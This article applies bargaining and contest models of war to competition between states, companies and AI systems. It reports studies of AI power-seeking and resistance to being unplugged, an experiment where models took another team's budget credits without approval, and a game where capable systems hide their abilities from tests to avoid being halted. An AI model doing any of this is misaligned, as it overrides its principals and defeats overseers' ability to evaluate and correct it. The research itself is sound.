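# Conflict over resources between people, states and advanced AI systems, and proposals to prevent it

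## Actors, resources and the bargaining model of war

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could greatly increase the world's wealth and power and change who holds them. Governments, companies, smaller groups and perhaps AI systems would compete for these gains and for the chips, electricity, land and political authority they depend on. Most such competition ends in a purchase, contract, election or treaty. Some ends in violence, which is hard to explain because fighting destroys part of what the parties are fighting over.

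The usual tool for studying that problem is the bargaining model of war, in which war is a failure to agree on a division that both sides would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon developed the best-known version, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), to explain wars between states. Writers on AI have since borrowed the model. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, for example, applies it to conflict between people and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

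### The competitors

States hold most of the world's armed force, and in a dispute between countries, a state is hard to separate from the AI companies on its territory. In the United States, companies rather than the government have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026) concede this in *Demonstrating Restraint* but still treat the government as the actor that matters, since it can buy what the companies make. In 2025 the government made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. Foreign governments may also assume that a company and its government are more closely linked than they are. After AlphaGo, a program from what is now Google DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state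 power. Within a single country, however, a government and a company can be opponents over ownership and tax.

An AI-assisted actor is a state, company or smaller group whose power comes largely from AI systems that serve it. People who study AI risk have long argued about whether a small group of this kind could threaten a state. The question came up in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards and that disease had contributed greatly to the conquests. A later reply was that an AI system could recruit human factions the same way. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small, suddenly productive firm would start seizing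 the world's resources, and thought it likelier that somebody would confiscate the firm's. He made an exception for the case where AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity on earth, in which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Small groups are therefore serious contenders mainly if AI abilities jump faster than everyone else can react.

The remaining competitor is misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. It is dangerous because it does not obey people, unlike the systems that make an AI-assisted group dangerous by obeying it. In Goldstein's analysis, misaligned AI could be a single very capable system, a swarm of identical copies, or an organisation of different systems acting under some agreement.

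### What they could compete for

The physical inputs to AI, which are chips, energy, land and raw materials, come together in data centres. These are worth capturing, but they are also vulnerable to attack because they are large, immobile and easy to find. Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that this was probably the first time anyone had deliberately aimed air strikes at data centres in a conflict. It gave as a reason to expect more that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026)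 lists such strikes beside cyberattack, economic coercion and diplomacy as means by which states compete over control of AI. The Iranian strikes, though, were attempts to deny a resource to an opponent rather than capture it, since a bombed data centre is of no use to the attacker either.

Other prizes are claims on what the inputs produce. A shareholder in an AI company has a claim on its income, and whoever controls the government can tax that income or take the shares. Space is the largest and most distant prize. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that most physical resources are there. The first to reach a region can shut others out of it.

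The most extreme form of political control is what Bostrom's 2014 book called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. Patell and Guest add a requirement of duration, so the holder must be able to get its way by every instrument of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

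The size of the lead also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm rivals who had only today's systems but give no such advantage over rivals slightly behind. Spies can keep the gap small, since present security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model. The paper leaves open the possibility that each AI system helps to design a better one, so that a short lead grows into a long one. History offers little guidance. A participant in the 2014 reading group thought that the United States might have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost far more than a few cities in 1941 and 1942 and recovered. No one has shown that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable, but a government may act on the fear that a rival is about to get one.

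### Misalignment and the drive for resources

States and companies have obvious reasons to want more resources. The argument that an AI system would also want them has two steps, the first about how it could come to have unwanted goals and the second about why resources would be useful for almost any such goals.

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals line by line, and a system learns whatever earns the reward. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) retells several cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, developers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top when the system let go. The system learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall. In other cases the reward is sound, but the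 system learns a goal from it that fails to carry over to new surroundings. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

Omohundro's example for the second step is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Computing power would improve its play and money would buy books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, and its goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks. It also has a reason to prevent being unplugged, since that would end the winning. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of success for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even a system with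 a modest goal may seek more resources if they are easy enough to get. A system that wants exactly 32 paperclips can build them and then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the system has no reason to stop as long as checking uses up nothing it values. Bostrom added an important qualification for conflict, which is that all this holds most clearly for an agent without rivals. Among agents of similar power, there are strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

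Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. He writes that money would serve most of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it, and failures of the block-stacking kind fall far short of showing this. He also put a thought experiment of Stuart Russell's to GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best language models, asking whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cancer cure faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the older examples assumed, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the means to act.

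Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these two, using a mathematical model of an agent with randomly drawn final goals. The paper finds some truth in the claim that power is useful by default. But the claim often predicts little about what an agent will do, because in many situations no one can rank the agent's options by power without already knowing its goals. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

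In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models seven realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget, and the shortcut was to take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling a model that the task was critical made no comparable difference. The stakes were small and the researchers do not claim to know why the models acted as they did, so the test cannot settle a dispute about world domination. But it suggests that how often models take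 what belongs to others depends heavily on whether they have a permitted way to reach their goal.

Omohundro writes that an agent can get resources from others "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A party that wants more resources could use any of these, including trade, so its desire for more doesn't by itself explain why it would choose a violent one. Fearon asked why states make that choice.

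### Why fighting is a puzzle

Fearon argues that an explanation of war must show why the two sides did not reach a settlement without fighting. Both know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Whatever settlement the war eventually produces, both would do better to adopt it at the start and keep what the fighting would consume. Historians often explain a war by showing that each side expected to gain from it, but this does not show what prevented such a settlement. Nor is it enough to point out that no world government exists to prevent wars, or that one side was growing stronger.

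The model behind the objection is short. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. An agreement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both greater than zero. On average, then,

- war is worth p − a to A, so A prefers any agreement in which x is more than p − a;
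- war is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B prefers any agreement in which 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b.

Every share for A between p − a and p + b is better than war for both sides. This set of shares is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so the range is not empty if fighting costs anything.

Suppose that A has a 60% chance of winning and that each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. Then p is 0.6, a and b are both 0.1, and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. War is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. These two values are the disagreement point, meaning the payoffs if bargaining fails. They add up to 0.8 because war destroys the other 0.2. If the two sides agree that A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

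The costs a and b are relative to the value of the prize. When A has more to win, the same casualties and damage give a smaller a, and the bargaining range narrows.

The peaceful division in this model need not be fair. *War as a Commitment Problem*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (2006), shows this by adding a status quo. If A starts with only 0.4 of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, A would rather fight, since war is worth 0.5 to it. If B knows this, its best choice is to hand over another 0.1 and keep 0.5, because fighting would leave it with 0.3. A gains territory or money solely because it could have fought. The same reasoning applies to any scheme for dividing the gains from AI. Fair or not, a division keeps the peace only while each party's share is worth at least what it could expect from fighting, and a change in p can push a once stable division out of that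 range.

Fearon identified three reasons rational parties can fail to agree on a division within the bargaining range. First, each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and the other cannot simply take its word because each has a motive to exaggerate. Second, there may be a commitment problem, in which a suitable division exists but one side cannot credibly promise to honor it because that side will later gain by breaking its promise. Third, the prize may be impossible to divide.

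### Indivisible goods

If the only possible values of x are 0 and 1, no settlement falls in the range from 0.5 to 0.7. Whichever side gets nothing prefers to fight, since war has an expected value of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Fearon's historical example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could occupy. France and Prussia quarrelled over it before their war of 1870.

Fearon did not think this happened often, because there are ways to divide what looks indivisible. One is a side payment. A takes the whole prize and pays B something worth between 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves A with between 0.5 and 0.7 and puts both sides back inside the range. Governments used to do this openly. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. A and B can also draw lots. If A has a 60%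 chance of winning, the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.3 from war. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lot to avoid killing one another over them. Rival claimants could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but Spanish politics would have made that impossible. Fearon suspected that most supposedly indivisible issues are like this, and that compromise is usually ruled out by domestic politics rather than by the nature of the issue.

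Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war at all. War over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds without the damage of fighting. A bargain that both prefer to war therefore always exists, even for leaders who enjoy a gamble, whom Fearon had set aside. But the loser of the draw still has an army and may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Other scholars disagree about how much indivisibility matters in practice, and some trace long disputes over sacred sites and ethnic homelands to it. Powell's argument is compatible with those cases, but it attributes them to the lack of anyone who can hold the loser to the deal rather than to the nature of the prize.

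Most of what the competitors in AI want is easy to divide. Electricity, chips and company shares come in units, and land and orbits have boundaries. A decisive strategic advantage is the exception, since by definition only one party can have it. The standard remedies for indivisibility, lotteries and side payments, look weak in this case. The winner of a lottery would be strong enough to cancel any side payment it had promised, so the loser would have a strong reason to reject the result while it still could. On Powell's reading, this is an extreme commitment problem.

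### Limits of the model

The model treats each side as a single actor with a single set of costs. Fearon acknowledged this in a footnote, and added that he thought the alternative, in which leaders may collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, was very important in practice. If A's leader bears none of the cost and expects a private gain worth 0.15 from the fighting, in office, reputation or money, the least that the leader will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.75. B will concede no more than 0.7, so there is no longer a bargaining range between B and A's leader, though there is still one between B and A's population. Powell describes a related case in which factions inside one country cannot trust one another to share its wealth, and their quarrel leads to a war abroad that the country would never have fought as a single actor. AI companies, governments and militaries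 also have factions, and a population of AI systems might too.

The simple version also leaves out what each side must spend to keep the peace, which Powell treats as a cause of war in its own right. Suppose that a war would settle the dispute for good, but A and B can stay at peace only by each spending 0.15 of the prize on arms. Peace then leaves 0.7 of the prize to share. A wants at least 0.5 and B at least 0.3, so no division satisfies both.

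The model has a more serious limit for this subject when one side can win at almost no cost. If p is 0.99 and a is 0.001, A will accept nothing below 0.989, which leaves B at most 0.011. A bargain still exists, but B gives up nearly everything in it. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power for this reason, remarking that strategic models don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". A party with a decisive strategic advantage would stand in that relation to everyone else. The cost of war would no longer protect the weaker side, which would have to rely on what the stronger side happened to want, or on arrangements the two had made while war between them would still have been costly, if those arrangements could still bind.

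## Whether abundance removes the reasons to fight

So far the prize has had a fixed size, so A could gain only what B gave up. Advanced AI could make it far larger. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technologist Eric Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. Fighting over them might come to seem silly, since cooperation would be a safer way to gain. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, illustrates the argument with two actors who each hold half of a total that then grows a thousandfold. If one seizes 90% of the new total, the other still has 200 times what it owns today. The greedy actor has 1,800 times its present wealth, compared with 1,000 times under an equal split, but it has risked a war to get the extra. Whether the extra is worth that risk depends on how much an actor values further resources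 once it already has a great many.

### Logarithmic and linear actors

Economists represent such valuations with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Under logarithmic utility, every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to the score, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Under linear utility, every extra unit adds the same amount.

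Suppose an actor owns one unit of wealth today and the future prize is a million units. It can accept a guaranteed 1% of the prize, or it can fight, with a 60% chance of getting everything and a 40% chance of keeping only its present wealth. Fighting causes no other losses. If the actor's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its wealth, the guaranteed 10,000 units are worth 4, the whole prize 6 and its present wealth 0. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the actor takes the 1%, and it would settle for any share above about 0.4%. An actor whose utility is linear in wealth compares 10,000 units with an average of 600,000 and fights, unless someone offers it about 60% of the prize.

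The logarithmic actor is peaceful because the prize is large. If the prize were only ten units, the actor would accept no less than about 40%. A larger prize does not make the linear actor more peaceful, and may even make it harder to satisfy. The bargaining range narrows as the prize grows, unless war would also destroy much of the prize. When the range is very narrow, a small error about who would win is enough to prevent a deal.

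Even the logarithmic actor needs to believe that it will receive its 1%. If it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to cheat and leave it with only its present wealth, the offer is worth less than 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and it prefers to fight. A rival that knows how little this actor will accept also has reason to offer it very little, so the peace could be extremely unequal.

Both actors have insatiable goals, meaning that more resources always remain valuable to them, however many they already hold. An actor with a satiable goal can meet it in full, after which it has no use for the rest of the prize. The risk of war depends more on how quickly extra resources lose value than on whether they ever become worthless.

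### Which actors resemble which

As people get richer, the value most of them place on more food, housing and medicine falls at least as fast as a logarithmic utility function implies. Drexler points out that such a function assigns equal value to doubling an income of $100,000 and doubling one of $100 million, although most people would care far more about the first. This strengthens the case that abundance reduces the reasons to fight. But the argument also requires people to face the whole expansion as, in effect, one decision. If growth comes in small steps, people dispute a moderate gain at each step, and Drexler accepts that even a 50% expansion leaves strong incentives for greed.

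Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* raises a further difficulty while discussing whether very rich people would become altruistic. As people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that fade quickly and spend the rest of their money on those that fade slowly. Some of these lasting wants may be generous, but someone might also value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Current evidence for generosity is weak. By the essay's estimate, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their wealth could earn.

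A desire too weak to notice today could therefore determine how someone behaves later. Suppose the logarithmic actor's score also includes one hundred-thousandth of a point for every unit it owns. This makes no visible difference at its present wealth. But the whole prize now scores 6 + 10 = 16, so the fight is worth 9.6, while a certain 1% is worth only 4.1. The actor would previously have settled for 0.4%, but now it would rather fight than accept 1%.

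It is less clear whether abundance would remove states' reasons to fight. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it, and that leaders now on top are unlikely to gamble on a new world order. A state that valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent between those two options if fighting caused no losses, so the argument assumes either that additional resources matter less the more a state has or that fighting does cause losses. Both assumptions are plausible for a government that wants prosperity for its citizens, but less so for one that wants to spread a religion or an ideology as widely as possible.

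An AI system's goal could be one that limited resources satisfy or one that is open-ended. Bostrom's example of a system that wants exactly 32 paperclips would gain very little from further resources, so a small offer might persuade it not to fight. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that extreme amounts of power or resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. Nobody knows which kind of goal training tends to produce. A system with an open-ended goal might still leave people something if keeping them took almost none of its resources, but that would depend on whether it had any reason to give up even a small amount.

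Some actors would be harder to satisfy by sharing than those who value resources linearly, because each additional unit would be worth more to them than the last. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent that wants to build one huge happy brain and thinks the brain's value rises with the square of its size. Half the available matter gives this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, so it prefers an even chance of getting everything. Two such agents with equal chances of winning everything would each demand about 71% of the matter, so no division can satisfy both. They could draw lots, if the loser would accept the result. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

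### What growth cannot multiply

Even if two countries both become a thousand times richer, only one can be the richest. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Here, any gain to one side is a loss to the other, however large the economy. Political control is similar. Growth can raise every citizen's income, but a country still has only one government, and controlling it becomes more valuable as the economy grows.

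Security also depends on relative strength. A country with an army twice the size of its neighbour's is no safer after both armies grow tenfold. If growth is uneven, the country that falls behind can be in more danger even if it is richer than ever, for example because a rival has claimed most of the solar system's energy. In his article, Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He also asserts that defence can be made strong enough for unequal neighbours to live safely together, but leaves the proof to further work. Much of the case that abundance removes the reasons to fight depends on that assertion, because a state that fears conquest will want more resources even if its citizens have everything they could consume.

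### The contest model

Preparing to take or keep a larger share uses up wealth even if no fighting follows. In the standard contest model, each contestant chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If A spends 3 and B spends 1, A has a 75% chance of winning, and neither recovers what it spent.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) explains why disarmament is unstable in this model. If B spent nothing, A could win with almost no weapons, so at least one side always has a reason to arm. If A spends x and B spends y on a prize worth V, A's expected gain is Vx/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², and A stops when this falls to 1. Because the sides are alike, x equals y and the expression becomes V/(4x), so each side spends a quarter of V and together they spend half.

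With n equal contestants, the same reasoning gives total spending of V(n − 1)/n, which is 90% of the prize when there are ten contestants. Each of the ten can then expect a net gain of 1% of the prize, compared with 10% if they divided it equally without a contest.

A larger prize draws more spending because each additional unit of spending can win more. If the prize V doubles, total spending and the contestants' expected profit both double, so the contestants gain from growth, but the contest consumes the same fraction of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) is among the works that attribute this constant fraction to linear costs. It also analyses a different contest, in which costs rise with the square of effort and the fraction grows with the prize.

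The result changes if contestants value additional resources less as they gain more, and only then can abundance make a contest almost disappear. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, study contestants who divide a prize in proportion to their spending. With n contestants, the fraction of the prize they spend in total is (n − 1)/n multiplied by the value each puts on one more unit of its share. Suppose two contestants each own one unit and have logarithmic utility, scaled so that at their present wealth one more unit is worth one unit of spending. Together they spend about 0.83 units on a prize of ten units, and about 1 unit on a prize of a million. If they valued every unit equally, they would spend 500,000 on the larger prize.

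People in laboratories tend to spend more than the model predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies and found significant overspending in 28, with a median excess of 72%. In one experiment, two-person groups overspent by 30% and nine-person groups by 230%, so the nine together spent nearly three times the value of the prize. Mistakes explain some of this, since people spent less when they had less to spend. But in another experiment more than 40% of the participants paid to compete for a prize of zero, so some apparently valued winning itself. The participants were competing for small sums and did not represent governments. Spending may also be lower in long struggles. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that contestants who fight a series of battles always spend less, on average, than the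 prize is worth, partly because falling behind discourages them.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, cite a finding that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when only one has oil and that oil is very near the border as when neither has oil. Another study in their survey found that discovering a giant oilfield raised the likelihood of armed conflict inside a country by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of 10 percent. They also report that low economic growth makes civil war more likely, so wealth spread through an economy seems to have a different effect from wealth that an armed group can capture in one place. Income from a few AI companies and data centres could resemble oil wealth more than ordinary growth, although a captured data centre is harder to operate than a captured oil well.

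Competitors can also accept more danger in order to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4%. Gan attributes roughly two-thirds of the difference in probability to the contest and the rest to each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the model shows how a prize could drive a race but doesn't estimate how dangerous the present one is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when the danger is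 high enough relative to the profits, each of two rival firms would rather stop, provided that the other stops too.

Secure ownership discourages spending on conflict by making that spending less effective at taking what someone else holds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas include a version of the model in which one side has an advantage at equal spending, as a defender often does. If equal spending gives the owner a 90% chance of keeping the prize, total spending falls from 50% of the prize's value to 18%. At 99%, it falls to about 2%. This works even if both sides always want more.

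Such security is expensive. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at more than $2 trillion, about 2.3% of world output, excluding police, courts and locks. Security also doesn't help before anyone owns the prize. If a government announces that it will give out permanent rights to some new source of wealth, contestants compete over who gets them by hiring lobbyists and lawyers instead of soldiers. That is usually much better than war, but it can still consume much of the prize.

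### Compromise between different values

Actors who always want more resources may still have little to fight about if they want different ones. Tomasik imagines two movements with equal chances of controlling the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. Each side scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, while keeping some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both are better off accepting it, since they get 60 for certain.

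Two groups can both gain from a trade because they value different things, so neither has to want less. In an example from Forethought's essay on compromise, people with conventional values get the Milky Way, a minority who want as much happiness as possible get all the other reachable galaxies, and both get nearly everything they hoped for. Groups can also trade if one is more patient or more willing to take risks than the other. Sometimes the same resources can serve two aims at once, as in a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

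Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people with mostly selfish wants can gain too, by jointly paying for things they all care about a little. Suppose each of ten people values a unit spent on themselves at 1 and a unit spent on ending poverty at 0.2. Acting alone, each spends on themselves. If they all agree to give one unit apiece to ending poverty, each gives up 1 in value and gets 2 (ten units at 0.2 each).

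Two actors gain less from compromise when they want the same resources for incompatible uses. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god may agree about almost everything else, but no temple would satisfy both. If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, they have nothing to trade, and a settlement only spares them the damage of fighting. Some people also refuse to trade what they hold sacred for money. Tomasik notes that offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may exchange one sacred value for another.

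Threats are a more serious problem, because knowing what someone cares about makes it easier to threaten them as well as to trade with them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She could offer to treat animals well in return for something she wants, or threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays her. If he pays, he loses resources to someone who would otherwise have had no reason to harm animals. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he may end up worse off than if they had never been able to bargain. Greater wealth would give Bob more to pay with, but it would also let Alice make a larger threat.

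## Hidden capabilities and misjudged strength

In the examples so far, A and B both knew the odds of winning. Suppose instead that A does not know how strong B is. B would win a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

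- If A offers 0.5, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.5.
- If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8. A strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If q is the chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q to A, or 0.8 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. If q is 0.3, the low offer is worth 0.65. A makes it, accepting a 30% risk of war, and has reasoned correctly even if war follows. Fearon proved more generally that A's best demand carries some risk of war unless A's own costs of fighting are too large. This risk can arise even if the two sides agree about the odds of victory, as long as A is unsure how much B minds fighting.

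B cannot solve this by claiming to be strong, because a weak B would make the same claim to get 0.5 instead of 0.2. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make its warnings more believable by taking steps that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but these steps are convincing largely because they make war more likely.

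Bargaining can also fail because both sides are optimistic. Suppose war would cost each side a tenth of the prize's value. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance, A wants at least 0.6 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole prize. No division satisfies both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. With estimates that far apart, the combined costs of war would have had to be about half the value of the prize for any settlement to look acceptable to both. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to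 win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

### Measuring AI systems

Goldstein expects such failures to be unusually common between people and AI systems. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There are no past wars between people and AI to learn from, and such a war might be fought over information and control of the internet rather than territory. Chemical and biological weapons might not affect the AI side, which might make decisions in nanoseconds. Examining the systems' inner workings is of limited help because developers have little insight into the strategies that training produces, and those strategies may change outside the test setting.

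If victory is equally hard for both sides to predict, they may still agree about the odds. In the model, if B knew no more about its own strength than A does, and both put the chance that B is strong at 30%, both would estimate B's chance of winning at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. Both would then prefer any share for B between 0.29 and 0.49 to war.

Goldstein gives several reasons to doubt that people and AI systems would agree on their chances of winning a conflict. They may analyse the same data in different ways. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also treat their own victory as certain, and bluffing is more effective against an opponent who knows little to begin with. Fearon would not count differences in analysis as a fully rational cause of war, because perfectly rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Governments are not perfectly rational,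 so this distinction matters less for predicting war than for preventing it, because sharing data can reveal what one side is hiding but may do little if the two sides interpret the data differently. Goldstein therefore also suggests designing AI systems to analyse information much as people do.

Governments face a similar problem in judging one another's AI systems, and recent tests of hacking ability show how quickly an estimate can go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI systems can complete reliably, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's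 GPT-5.5, then performed well above the trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* explains that the tests had become too easy for them, which left their true level very uncertain.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for AI systems to attack. Results can change even between versions of the same model. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview broke through one network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

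The institute built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But a setup error had given the model a head start, its safeguards against hacking were off, and no security team was defending the network.

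A foreign government that judged American hacking ability by Sol's results would soon have underestimated it badly, while one that relied on Astra's perfect score might overestimate what the model could do against an alert defender. The two models were much closer on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single tasks in attacking networks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 52% in evading detection, compared with 51%. It also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Even OpenAI, which had far better access than any rival, said while Astra was still unreleased that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. That level covers systems that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

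### Reasons to appear weak

In the first example, B was weak and wanted to look strong, but a strong party has a motive to look weak if others would respond to its strength by stopping or attacking it. Mohseni (2026) analyses this motive in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, using a game between people and an AI system. The system may or may not be highly capable, and it may or may not be aligned, which means giving some weight to how well people do. People see the result of a capability test and then halt the system or let it continue. A capable system can hide its ability, but doing so makes it somewhat worse off, and the test detects some attempts.

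Suppose that 30% of highly capable systems are misaligned, and that letting one continue is worth 1 to people if it is aligned and −4 if it is misaligned. The average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so people who know only that a system is highly capable will halt it. A capable system that shows its ability therefore gets nothing. If it values continuing at 1 and a test catches half of the systems that hide their ability, hiding gives it an average of at least 0.5 minus any loss from hiding itself. It gains by hiding if that loss is below 0.5.

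This is just as true of an aligned system, which has slightly more to gain because it also values the good it would do for people if they let it continue. Under Mohseni's conditions, every highly capable system hides its capabilities, so catching one doing so is no evidence that it is misaligned.

The result needs all of the following conditions:

- Capability and alignment are independent, so a capable system is no more or less likely to be aligned than a weak one.
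- People would halt a system if they knew only that it was highly capable.
- Hiding costs the system less than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.
- Highly capable systems are not too common. Otherwise people would stop trusting low scores and halt those systems as well. If a weak system is worth 1 to people, the limit in this example is 80% of all systems.
- Neither side chooses its action at random.

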